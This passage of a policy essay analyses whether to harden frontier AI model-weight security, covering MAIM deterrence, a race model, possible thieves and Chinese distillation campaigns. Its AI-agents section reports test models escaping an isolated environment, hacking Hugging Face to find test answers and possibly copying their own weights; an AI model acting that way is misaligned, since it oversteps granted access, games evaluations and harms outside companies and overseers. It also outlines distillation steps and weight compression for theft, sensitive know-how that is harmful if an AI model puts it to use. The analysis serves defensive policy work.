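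Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, add that MAIM relies on stopping a project before it finishes, unlike nuclear deterrence, which relies on punishing an attack after it comes. Their main example of an activity that should provoke sabotage is "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement.

MAIM gives reasons both to strengthen weight security and to limit it. *Superintelligence Strategy* combines deterrence with nonproliferation, which includes keeping dangerous capabilities away from terrorists, so weights must be protected from at least non-state thieves. But Hendrycks and Khoja warn against hardening AI projects against sabotage in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. They list the lax security of most laboratories among the reasons why sabotage is feasible. If a country hardened its project and refused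 calls for transparency and negotiation, they write, other states would have "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* says this kind of deterrence needs security strong enough to stop non-state actors but weak enough for countries to watch and sabotage each other's projects. That would be roughly SL3 on RAND's scale.

Whether protection against theft also prevents sabotage depends on the measure.

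| Measure | Effect on theft | Effect on sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on outgoing data | Makes copying the weights very slow | Little, since an attacker can still send harmful code in |
| Isolated network that runs only signed code | Blocks most remote theft | Blocks most remote tampering |
| Staff vetting and a two-person rule | Hinders insiders who copy | Hinders insiders who tamper |
| Data centres spread out or underground | Little, or harmful if there are more sites to guard | Makes physical attack harder |

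A government that wanted to protect its weights without ruling out sabotage could begin with the limit on outgoing data. The draft SL5 standard includes the first three measures, so it would block much of the quiet sabotage along with the theft, though some sabotage could still get through. The Stuxnet cyberattack damaged Iranian nuclear equipment even though the control system had no internet connection. Brundage notes that Stuxnet reportedly cost about a billion dollars, which is also the upper limit of the budget RAND assigns to the most serious state operations.

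The world might be more dangerous if quiet sabotage became very hard, because a government that could no longer spoil a rival's training run would have to either accept defeat or start a war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that with AI projects highly resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, and the situation would be dangerously unstable.

Theft may also make war less likely. A government that can copy a rival's best model has less reason to bomb the data centre that produced it. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that stealing models could keep China close to the United States even if its own industry fell behind. In the comments, a reader defending MAIM called the theft of weights "arguably a type of maiming attack" because it narrows the gap between the two countries. Hendrycks and Khoja write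 that countries with weak AI industries, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if they lost hope of sabotaging or stealing the best models. Losing this effect is a real drawback of stopping theft, even though an American official would find it hard to accept theft in exchange for peace.

If MAIM's many critics are right, much of this objection to security fails. Wildeford and Delaney find that MAIM lacks most of what made nuclear deterrence reliable. AI improves gradually, so a government may not know when to act, whereas a missile launch is unmistakable. Sabotage might also fail, or the threat of severe retaliation might deter anyone from trying it. Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative in which the United States hardens its projects, hides their progress and threatens massive retaliation for any attack. They admit that this is risky, though not obviously riskier than MAIM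 without agreed limits.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work with vague limits, and that many of the dangers come from the race itself. Another objection is harder to answer. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that MAIM requires countries to observe each other's progress, which is more difficult than its supporters admit. If Chinese spies could never see enough to judge an American project, tighter security would take away little that China could rely on.

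In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND political scientist Mazarr draws the opposite conclusion from the Cold War. He argues that nuclear peace rested on each side knowing it could not destroy the other's weapons in a first strike. He would therefore disperse and harden AI systems so that nobody could expect a surprise attack to succeed. He also proposes much better intelligence about the other side's AI development and formal promises not to attack it. He and two RAND colleagues had earlier warned that MAIM could lead to "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

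The comparison with nuclear weapons is inconclusive, because hidden missile submarines protected each country's ability to retaliate, while a hardened AI project protects what the rival fears. Mazarr answers that superintelligence will probably arrive in many small steps and at different speeds in different fields, so no single project will suddenly give one country absolute power. Hendrycks and Khoja think AI that does its own research could produce such a jump. If they are right, hardening could well provoke an attack. Mazarr's case for resilience is much stronger if progress is gradual, because a rival then has less to fear from a hardened project.

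The priorities of people who work on security go against this view. The leaders whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI first. They treated both theft and sabotage as threats to stop, and did not suggest that leaving some room for sabotage might be useful.

How alarming the security looks may depend on who provides it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* contrasts a military-style national project with a "light-touch" approach, in which companies remain in charge and the government helps with security or requires some of it. China would have less reason to see the light-touch approach as a bid for dominance, because the companies would appear to be doing business much as usual. The paper leaves open which kinds of security might do harm by reducing what other countries can see.

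China's intentions affect how much harm a lockdown does. A hostile racer would attack American projects if it expected to benefit, regardless of their security. A rival that also fears catastrophe is more worrying, because it might want to cooperate but misread the lockdown. A sincere partner might misread it too, but would probably ask for an explanation first. To reassure either of them, the United States would have to offer another way to check what their spies could no longer see, such as inspections.

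Even a tiny added risk of war would matter in the earlier example. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that security raises the yearly chance of a war costing $10 trillion by one in 10,000. The expected cost is $1 billion a year, as much as the security package. *K* is then −1, and if China poses no threat of theft, the break-even loss from a theft by others doubles from $50 billion to $100 billion. Nobody can estimate the chance of war that precisely, and if Mazarr is right that resilience makes war less likely, a reduction of the same size would be worth $1 billion a year in security's favour. This uncertainty makes it hard to call SL5 no-regret with any confidence, but it mostly doesn't apply to the lower levels, which leave states able to watch and sabotage.

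### Racing, with and without theft

A race to superintelligence could end in disaster even if no country attacked another. "The Manhattan Trap", a game-theory paper by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, found that such a race would raise the risks of great-power war and of losing control of AI, and would threaten liberal democracy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war*. Locking down the laboratories is meant to help a country win the race, but it may make the race worse if it makes each country more suspicious of the other.

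An older and much simpler model, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), can show which parts of this worry are justified. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. When μ is large, differences in capability affect who wins more than differences in safety do.

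A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who succeeds, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

How careful the teams are depends on what they know. If every team knows every capability, the best team wins, and its safety depends on its lead over the second team, Δ. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, and that number is also roughly what winning would be worth to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The two are equal when

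*s* = Δ / *e*.

The leader can be this careful, up to full safety, without tempting the second team to overtake it. With a small lead or a bitter rival, the leader has to take more risks.

If no team knows any capability, even its own, each has the same 1/*n* chance of winning. Lowering safety by a tiny amount ε raises that chance by ε/μ, and each extra bit of chance is worth *s* × *e*. It also adds a risk of disaster worth ε/*n*. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives *s* = μ/(*en*), again with a maximum of 1. In the third case, a team knows only its own capability *x*, and its safety is *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), so weak teams gamble the most. Putting numbers for two teams into the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues gives these chances of disaster:

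| Enmity (*e*) and range of capability (μ) | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| *e* = 0.5, μ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| *e* = 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In all three rows, the teams are safest when they know nothing. In the first two, knowing about the rival adds to the danger, because a leader who can see someone close behind will take more risks. But Armstrong and colleagues point out that when enmity is low and capability matters little compared with risk-taking, as in the bottom row, teams are safer knowing about each other than knowing only about themselves.

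This supports secrecy to a limited extent. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams keep their knowledge private when enmity or the importance of capability is high, and share more when both are low. But they also note that secrecy can make it harder to build trust, which is one way to lower enmity. Their result concerns knowledge of how capable each team is, and a company can protect its weights while publishing its test scores. If the model is right, companies have a reason to give the government some of the test results that Toner wants disclosed, instead of publishing them. The safest case in the model is one in which companies don't know their own capabilities, and no security measure could bring that about.

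Theft is different because it gives the thief capability as well as information. The model doesn't include theft, but its formula for the leader's safety gives an idea of theft's likely effect. Suppose enmity is 1 and an American company leads by 0.6. The company can set its safety at 0.6, which leaves a 40% chance of disaster. If a rival then steals its AI model and both sides know the lead has shrunk to 0.1, the company's safety falls to 0.1 and the chance of disaster rises to 90%.

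If the company doesn't notice the theft, it keeps its safety at 0.6. The thief can then win by setting its own safety just below 0.5, and the chance of disaster is slightly above 50%. Oddly, then, a theft in this model is more dangerous when the victim finds out, because the victim panics. In real life the victim could also improve its defences or ask its government for help, and a stolen file would supply only part of what is needed to build the next system, so the direction of the effect is more believable than the percentages.

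If China were a sincere partner, enmity would be low and the same theft might do no harm. If *e* were 0.1, even a lead of 0.1 would be enough for full safety, so cutting the lead from 0.6 to 0.1 would not reduce safety. The model therefore supports the race argument when China is hostile but not when it is sincere.

The formula also implies, roughly, that until the leader reaches full safety, a security measure makes it more careful only if the measure increases the lead by a larger proportion than it increases enmity. For example, if better protection raised the lead from 0.3 to 0.4 but also raised enmity from 0.5 to 0.8, safety would fall from 0.6 to 0.5. No one knows whether real security measures provoke that much hostility.

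A thief from a third country could be a problem even if the United States and China trusted each other, because it would add another competitor. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, with enmity at 1 and μ at 2, going from two teams to three raises the chance of disaster from 42% to 53% if every team knows all the teams' capabilities, and from zero to 33% if no team knows any, including its own. More teams can reduce the danger if each knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. The model also gives each new team its own random capability, whereas a thief would start close to its victim, so the real effect is probably worse. The model applies only to thieves with the computing power and ambition to join the race, which excludes a criminal gang that wanted the AI for fraud.

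## Who besides the Chinese state might steal weights

The case for securing model weights holds regardless of China's intentions only if others might steal them too. Criminal gangs could hold a frontier model to ransom, other governments and rival companies would like to have one, and some employees already have access to the weights. In 2026, AI systems under test also broke into outside companies. However, none of these actors has been publicly caught stealing a frontier model.

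### The public record

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of anyone stealing model weights as of December 2025 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Nominees of more than 30 countries, including China, advised on the report. The main breaches disclosed between December 2025 and late October 2026 exposed logins, training data and internal files, and no AI company has confirmed losing the weights of a frontier model. Meta's and Mistral's models leaked after the developers had given them to people outside the company, not through break-ins. Meta had sent its weights to approved researchers, and Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of an early customer.

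We can infer little about the risk from so few years without a theft. Suppose five companies held weights worth stealing throughout 2023, 2024 and 2025, which makes 15 company-years. If each company faced a 3% chance of theft every year, the chance of no thefts would be 0.97<sup>15</sup>, or 63%. At 1% a year, it would be 86%. Seeing no thefts is therefore only about 1.4 times as likely at 1% as at 3%, so it is weak evidence for the lower risk. Even at 18% a year, there would be a one in twenty chance of no thefts.

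That calculation assumes that every theft becomes public. If the public heard of only one theft in three, a yearly risk of 3% would produce the same public record as a fully visible risk of 1%. A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, and RAND noted that most advanced intrusions go undiscovered for years. It concluded that estimates based only on detected attacks would systematically understate what advanced attackers can do.

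Companies also sometimes keep quiet about break-ins they do discover. In July 2024 the New York Times reported that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023. The hacker took details about the design of OpenAI's technology from a forum where employees discussed their work, but did not reach the systems where the company builds and stores its models. OpenAI's executives told the staff and the board in April 2023, but not the public or the FBI, reasoning that the hacker had taken no customer data and was probably a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

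In *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), Representative Casar, a Texas Democrat, acknowledged that OpenAI and Anthropic had given some information about their recent security incidents, but said neither had been as open as he and dozens of colleagues in Congress had asked in August.

The lack of known cases is mild evidence against criminal theft but almost no evidence against theft by a state. A gang that wanted money for a stolen model would have to approach a buyer or the victim, and people who used the model widely would probably attract attention. An intelligence service could keep its copy secret for years.

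For each kind of thief, the table lists the likely motive, the RAND level that should stop that thief, and the nearest public case.

| Possible thief | Motive | RAND level | Nearest public case | What the intruder or leaker got |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals | Ransom, resale, unmonitored use | SL3; SL2 for opportunists | Mercor, 2026 | Files of a company that supplies training data |
| Corporate spies | Catching up with a competitor | SL3 | Linwei Ding, 2022–23 | Designs for chips and data centres |
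| Insiders | Money, a grudge, principle, outside pressure | SL3 | Meta's model, 2023 | Weights |
| AI agents | Completing a task, possibly by copying themselves | None designed for them | Hugging Face, 2026 | Internal datasets and logins |
| Other states | Military and economic advantage | SL4; SL5 for a top priority | Microsoft, 2023–24 | Executives' email and some source code |

### Criminals

Criminals have already stolen valuable code from large technology companies. One of RAND's examples is Lapsus$, an extortion gang that took source code from Microsoft in 2022. In 2026 the same gang claimed Mercor as a victim. Mercor, a start-up valued at $10 billion, hires lawyers, doctors, engineers and journalists to produce training data for AI. Its customers include Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to Clubic's *Les secrets les mieux gardés de l'IA menacés après une fuite*. One break-in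 could therefore expose the methods of four competitors.

The attack began in March, when a group called TeamPCP hacked a security scanner and used it to steal the login of a developer of LiteLLM, a free tool for connecting programs to AI services. The group used that login to publish two poisoned versions of LiteLLM, which stayed online for about forty minutes. Mercor called itself "one of thousands" of victims, according to Biometric Update's *AI company's breached biometrics, ID document images make deepfake fraud easier*. In August, Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* that the poisoned versions might have exposed the logins of more than 2,500 organisations.

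Lapsus$ then offered Mercor's data for sale, advertising 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database and about three terabytes of recorded interviews. Mercor did not confirm that the material was genuine or how much had been taken. Lapsus$ did not advertise any model weights. The AI companies worried most that the files might reveal how they choose and label data and plan their training, and Meta suspended its work with Mercor.

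The breach is still some evidence of how well frontier companies can keep criminals out. At SL3, RAND expects a company's suppliers to be about as secure as the company itself. The frontier companies may be at roughly SL3, but Mercor held some of their secrets and was breached in an attack that wasn't aimed at it. A company could spend heavily on reaching SL4 while its contractors remained an easier way in. Making contractors more secure would be worthwhile against any thief and would probably cost much less than an isolated network.

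### What a gang could do with the file

An outsider first has to get several terabytes out unnoticed. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports compressing a small open model to about one-sixteenth of its size with little loss of quality. This suggests that stealing a frontier model might require transferring much less data than its file size implies, if the method works at that scale.

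A well-funded gang could probably run the model. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a three-terabyte model would need at least 22 of them. If each chip rents for $3 an hour, 24 chips would cost $72 an hour, or about $630,000 for a year of continuous use. RAND describes attackers in this class as having up to $1 million for a single operation, so the rental could fit within their budget. The gang would also need engineers who could work out the architecture and spread the model across several machines.

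Most criminals would find it easier to steal access to a model than to steal its weights. Someone who uses a victim's account needs no chips, and the victim gets the bill. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) describes a second attack on LiteLLM in October. LiteLLM's developers had accidentally published a master key in May and removed the file, but had not cancelled the key. An attacker used it to distribute a version of LiteLLM that stole users' logins. Within about four and a half hours of uploading that version, the attacker was trying stolen Amazon cloud accounts to see which AI models they could reach.

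An AI company can still see what a thief does with a stolen account. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Anthropic disclosed that people had used its Claude models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. The company banned and reported accounts that misused its models. Criminals whose requests would get an account closed therefore have the most reason to steal weights rather than a login. They may be few, but they include terrorists seeking weapons. RAND places those with enough money in the same class as crime syndicates.

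A stolen model may be hard to sell. A buyer can copy and resell the file as easily as the thief can, so the price may collapse after the first sale. An established company that bought the model would also risk prosecution, and the original developer might be able to prove where it came from. Brown and colleagues tested hidden watermarks in the weights as a way to prove this, and found that they needed few resources and were reasonably robust. A hostile government would worry much less about being found out. It might buy from a gang a model that its own spies had failed to steal, so an attack that SL3 should have stopped could do as much damage as one by a state.

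Criminal gangs are not always easy to tell apart from government hackers. Allan Liska, an analyst at the security company Recorded Future, thinks TeamPCP is clearly after money, but the group has also released a program that wipes cloud servers set to Iran's time zone.

A gang could make money from stolen weights without chips to run them or a buyer, by threatening to publish them unless the developer paid. A company whose income depends on being the only seller of its model might pay a lot. But it could never be sure that the gang had deleted its copy, and a gang that kept one could demand more money or sell the weights anyway. If the company refused to pay, the gang might publish the weights to make its next threat more credible, and then any government or terrorist group could obtain them.

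The loss from a criminal theft therefore depends mostly on where the file goes next. Suppose, with invented figures, that a gang has a 70% chance of only using the model or collecting a ransom, which costs the country $1 billion. It has a 20% chance of selling the model to a hostile government, which costs $50 billion, and a 10% chance of putting it on the open internet, which costs $200 billion. The average loss is $30.7 billion, of which less than $1 billion comes from the gang keeping the model to itself. In the earlier worked example, security costing $1 billion a year would pay for itself without any threat from China only if the average loss were at least $50 billion, so here it would not. If publication cost $400 billion instead, the average loss would rise to $50.7 billion and the security would just break even.

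### Corporate spies and insiders

The best-documented theft of secrets from a frontier AI company was committed by one engineer who wanted to start a business. Linwei Ding copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material from Google's network to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The documents described Google's AI chips, the networking hardware that connects them and the software that combines thousands of them into one supercomputer. The trade secrets the jury considered did not include model weights.

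Ding had meanwhile discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another. He told investors he could build a supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports prosecutors' claim that an intern used Ding's Google badge to make him appear to be in the office while he was in China promoting his company.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He ruled that the evidence did not prove that Ding, when he copied the files, knew or intended that this would benefit the Chinese government. The trade secret convictions stood, and on 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to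 one day less than a year in prison, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The standard range was zero to six months, which the judge considered too lenient. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to Ding, according to *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026). Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

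The weaker verdict is better evidence than the original one for the argument that doesn't depend on China's intentions. The surviving convictions concern a man who stole for his own business, and a sincere Chinese government might have known nothing about him. Prosecutors also showed that he applied to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai in late 2023, which complicates the evidence. Still, someone with the same ambitions could steal secrets whatever Beijing had agreed with Washington, and a year in prison may not deter a person who expects those secrets to make him rich.

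Ding's method would not have worked so easily for weights, because several terabytes will not fit in an email attachment the way two thousand pages of text can. At SL3, even authorised staff work with the weights only through software that makes copying them difficult. Algorithmic insights are harder to protect, and a competitor can get many of them by hiring the people who know them, which is usually legal and much less risky than stealing a model. That may be one reason there is no public case of one frontier company stealing another's weights.

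RAND's experts worried most consistently about insiders. They generally agreed that the danger was significant and deserved a major effort, but disagreed about many of the more exotic kinds of attack. SL2 does not cover insiders, and RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a company at that level. The leak of Meta's model in 2023 required no hacking skill, only someone with approved access who was willing to share the model. An employee of a frontier company might do the same out of anger at the company, out of a belief that everyone should have the model, or because a spy recruited or blackmailed them.

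Jacob Coxon trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years in all and left Anthropic in September 2026. He said in a podcast interview that he was 90% sure China had spies in both companies, according to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*. He gave thin grounds for this, saying that people inside the companies talked about spies, sometimes as a joke, and that the companies did not check their employees' backgrounds. He named nobody and admitted that he was no specialist in security procedures, according to Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de OpenAI y Anthropic dijo estar "90% seguro* (2026). World Journal's *Anthropic前研究員警告* noted that Coxon offered no evidence and reported that Paul Triolo, an expert on Chinese technology policy, called the claim very irresponsible.

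His claim is one former employee's belief, but the number is less surprising than it sounds. If a company has 5,000 employees, and each has a one in 2,000 chance of reporting to a foreign intelligence service, there is a 92% chance that at least one of them does. If only 50 of those employees can access the weights, the chance that the 50 include an informant is about 2.5%. The real figure would be higher, because a competent spy service would concentrate on those 50. Even so, the calculation suggests that a company can greatly reduce its risk by limiting who has access to the weights, without having to establish every employee's loyalty.

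Spies may also be looking for algorithmic secrets. In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he assumed that foreign spies had already obtained sensitive information from American AI companies. Techzine's *Anthropic CEO warns of Chinese spying on AI companies* reported that he expected them to target these secrets, which he said are sometimes only a few lines of code.

### AI agents

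In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in what it described as a highly isolated environment. The models found an unknown flaw in the software that supplied their programs, used it to reach the internet and broke into Hugging Face, according to ITPro's *An 'unprecedented cyber incident'*. They were looking for answers to the test, not for weights. Hugging Face said the breach had exposed internal datasets and users' logins. In August, *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that models Anthropic was testing had also hacked outside companies.

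Ofonagoro (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor*, wrote that incidents at all three companies reportedly involved a single testing contractor. As with Mercor, several competitors relied on the same outside firm.

An AI agent could steal model weights without wanting freedom or power. It might copy a model to another machine just to finish a task faster, much as OpenAI's models broke into a company to get a better score. It might also copy its own weights.

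RAND wrote its scale with human attackers in mind, so it doesn't specify which level would be enough against AI agents. An agent running on a company's own servers starts with some of an insider's access, and OpenAI's models could also find unknown flaws as a skilled hacker does. RAND tells companies at SL3 to assume that attackers have both advantages. But SL3 relies partly on people watching for suspicious behaviour, and a large group of agents could act faster than people can respond. The hardware limits on outgoing data that RAND introduces at SL4 would work however fast the agents acted. A company could adopt those limits without meeting the rest of SL4's requirements.

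### Other states

Foreign governments are the only human thieves on the list who clearly require all of SL4's protections. RAND's OC4 class includes many of the world's intelligence agencies, not only those of the most powerful countries. RAND cites an estimate that North Korea may spend $400 million to $800 million a year on cyber operations. That could pay for at least 40 operations at the OC4 limit of $10 million each.

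Russia could use a stolen model for hacking, weapons research or propaganda, and because its AI industry is weak, it has more to gain from theft than a country that can build its own. North Korea's hackers are best known for stealing cryptocurrency. They can spend that directly but would need to rent chips to run a stolen model, so a frontier model may not be their first choice. Governments friendly to the United States might also be tempted, especially if an American company refused to sell them its best model.

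There is no well-documented public case of a state other than China trying to steal a frontier developer's weights. The nearest is a Russian attack on Microsoft, whose cloud ran OpenAI's models. Microsoft said in January 2024 that hackers working for the Russian state had read the email of some senior executives, and in March that they had used what they found to access some of its source code. It reported no theft of weights. Even a government with the resources for SL4 attacks will use an SL1 mistake if it finds one, and these hackers got in by guessing the password of an old test account that lacked multifactor login, a precaution RAND lists at SL1.

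If China stole a model, others could find it easier to steal too. Russian spies who couldn't get into an American laboratory might be able to steal the copy from a less secure Chinese server. This could happen even if China were sincere and used its own copy carefully, so the small loss assumed in the earlier example for spying by a sincere partner may be too low.

SL4 would have to prevent a very large loss to pay for itself against these states alone. Suppose a company already has SL3, and moving to SL4 costs another $1 billion a year. If the move cuts the yearly chance of theft by a state other than China from 2% to 1%, it breaks even only if such a theft would cost $100 billion, as much as the earlier example assumed for a theft by a hostile China. A Russian copy might well do less damage than a Chinese one, since Russia has fewer chips to run it on and fewer companies that could build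 on it.

That calculation could change soon if Nevo is right that AI will make poorly funded attackers more capable, because SL4 would then protect against gangs as well as governments.

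## Whether stopping theft matters when capabilities spread by other routes

The losses in these examples depend on the thief getting something it could not soon have had anyway. But Chinese companies also train their own good models, learn from American models by asking them questions, and pick up research secrets from people who know them. A sceptic can therefore accept that somebody will try to steal weights and still doubt that the theft would change much. If Chinese developers match an American model within months, guarding its weights delays them only by those months. If they then publish their own model for anyone to download, Russia and the criminals get similar capabilities almost as soon.

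### How far ahead the United States is

Recent estimates of the American lead range from about six to eight months. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* gives an average of about seven months since 2023. Lohn said in April 2026 that Chinese models had tended to be about half a year behind, and in August Fist and colleagues put the lead at about eight months. One estimate is a multi-year average, Lohn's is a round number, and a two-month difference could easily come from the choice of models to compare, so these figures don't show that the lead grew over the summer.

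Published estimates of the lead over Chinese developers cover only models that outsiders can test, so stealing an unreleased model could save a thief more time than those estimates show. Suppose a company finishes a model three months before it starts selling it, and Chinese developers match it seven months after sales begin. Stealing the model on the day it was finished would save them ten months, three more than the published lead.

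The value of stolen American weights to thieves other than China depends on the gap between the best American models and the best open-weight models, which anyone can download. Lohn said Chinese companies had overtaken American ones in open models, so this gap is probably close to the gap between the best American and Chinese models, unless Chinese companies don't release their best ones.

Whether a lead of this size is worth protecting depends on the value of each month. In the earlier worked example, a theft by a hostile China cost $100 billion, and the security package would have broken even if the theft had cost $20 billion. If $100 billion is the value of an eight-month lead and every month counts equally, the package breaks even when theft saves China 1.6 months. To reject the package, a sceptic would have to expect China to catch up within about seven weeks without stealing the weights.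 If $100 billion is the value of a two-year lead, the break-even point is 4.8 months, and a six-month lead only just justifies the package.

### How distillation works

Developers routinely distil their own models, training smaller and cheaper ones on their answers. Distillation becomes adversarial when a company does it to a competitor's model at scale and against the competitor's terms. The method has five main steps, according to CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security in Washington, and Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026):

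1. The company gets access. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so Chinese companies go through resellers that run thousands of fraudulent accounts and replace each one that Anthropic closes.
2. It sends prompts aimed at a particular skill, such as writing software, in tens of thousands of variations. Some prompts ask the model to write out its reasoning step by step.
3. It filters errors and duplicates out of the data it has collected, often with the American model's help.
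4. It trains its own model to imitate the answers that remain.
5. It gives its own model harder problems and has the American model mark the attempts, so that its model learns which approaches succeed.

Distillation transfers less of a model than theft does, because a distiller gets only the model's answers to the questions it asked. Stolen weights contain all of the model's abilities, including ones nobody has noticed. The distiller's own model must also be good enough to learn from the answers. A weak model can pick up the style of an expert's answers without becoming able to solve new problems of the same kind.

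The answers also leave out much of what the American model computes. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, but customers usually see only the token it picks, and many American companies also hide the model's reasoning. The White House likewise wrote in an April 2026 memorandum that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original" (quoted in Defense One, 2026). The fifth step partly overcomes this limit, because a model that learns from its own attempts can find solutions its teacher never produced.

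### What Chinese companies have taken

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. OpenAI and Google also reported distillation of their models that month.

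Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimated that the exchanges with Claude came to between 150 billion and 400 billion tokens. CNAS compared this with the 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples that the research group Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. If all the companies' exchanges were of average length, MiniMax would have taken roughly 120 billion to 310 billion tokens, far more than the R1 dataset, and DeepSeek only 1.4 billion to 3.6 billion, less than that dataset. But Anthropic could count only the traffic it detected on its own models.

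In a White House memorandum on 23 April, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of deliberate, industrial-scale distillation, according to PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (2026). The Next Web reported that he promised to share intelligence with American AI companies and look for ways to hold the culprits accountable.

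The NSA, CISA and FBI went further on 8 September in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They also named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, and called distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' AI development. They thought the Chinese government probably knew about the distillation. They wrote that Moonshot had trained its Kimi-K3 model on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Anthropic introduced Fable 5 in June, so Moonshot apparently took at most three months to collect the data and train on it.

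Some of the agencies' details are puzzling. They list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train its R1 and V3 models, but DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August. Only later versions could have used GPT-5 data, so the list doesn't explain how DeepSeek built the original R1. The accusers also have their own interests. Anthropic supports controls on chip exports to China, and it used its findings to argue that Chinese progress did not show that the controls had failed.

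Nobody has measured how much of China's progress comes from distillation. CNAS says a proper test would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Researchers also lack the data and the starting model. Chinese models come closer to American ones in software engineering and science than in abstract puzzles. This could be because their developers distilled the more useful skills, or because they worked hardest on those skills themselves.

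CNAS argues that competitive companies would not put so much effort into distillation if it didn't help them. That is reasonable, but distillation could save them money while shortening their lag by only a few weeks. The value of guarding weights depends partly on how much distillation shortens the lag. If Chinese companies would be a year behind without it, rather than seven months, stopping it would greatly increase what a thief could gain from stolen weights. If they would be only eight months behind, the sceptic's argument would be almost unchanged.

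### What can be done about distillation

Most defences against distillation monitor accounts or change the answers they receive. The three agencies recommend watching for accounts that run day and night or reach their maximum usage as soon as they open. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), they also suggest giving suspected distillers less detailed reasoning or quietly switching them to a weaker model. A company that wrongly suspected a customer would be selling them a worse product without telling them.

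Distillers can spread their requests over several companies, so each sees only part of the campaign. A customer can also reach Claude through Amazon's cloud service, and Amazon promises not to share users' questions and answers with the model's developer. CNAS therefore wants the developers, the cloud companies and some resellers to exchange warning signs, and the government to make clear that antitrust and privacy law allow it. One reseller that openly advertises to Chinese companies lists the cost of banned accounts as an ordinary business expense.

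Opinions differ on whether distillation is a problem for engineers or governments to solve. OpenAI's Greg Brockman called it "definitely a technical issue" (Axios, *White House draws new AI line on China*, 2026). Kratsios has argued that distilled models may not hold up as detection improves (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). Just Security argues that technical defences will never be enough while Chinese companies face no real penalty, and proposes a series of sanctions. These would exempt dialogues on AI safety, to preserve the cooperation that China would want if it were sincere.

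The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which a House committee approved in April, would require the government to list the companies responsible and would authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. Lohn doubted that the bill was strong enough, and said it was unclear whether existing laws on hacking, copyright or economic espionage covered distillation. Lawfare published similar doubts about whether the White House's plan would deter Chinese laboratories.

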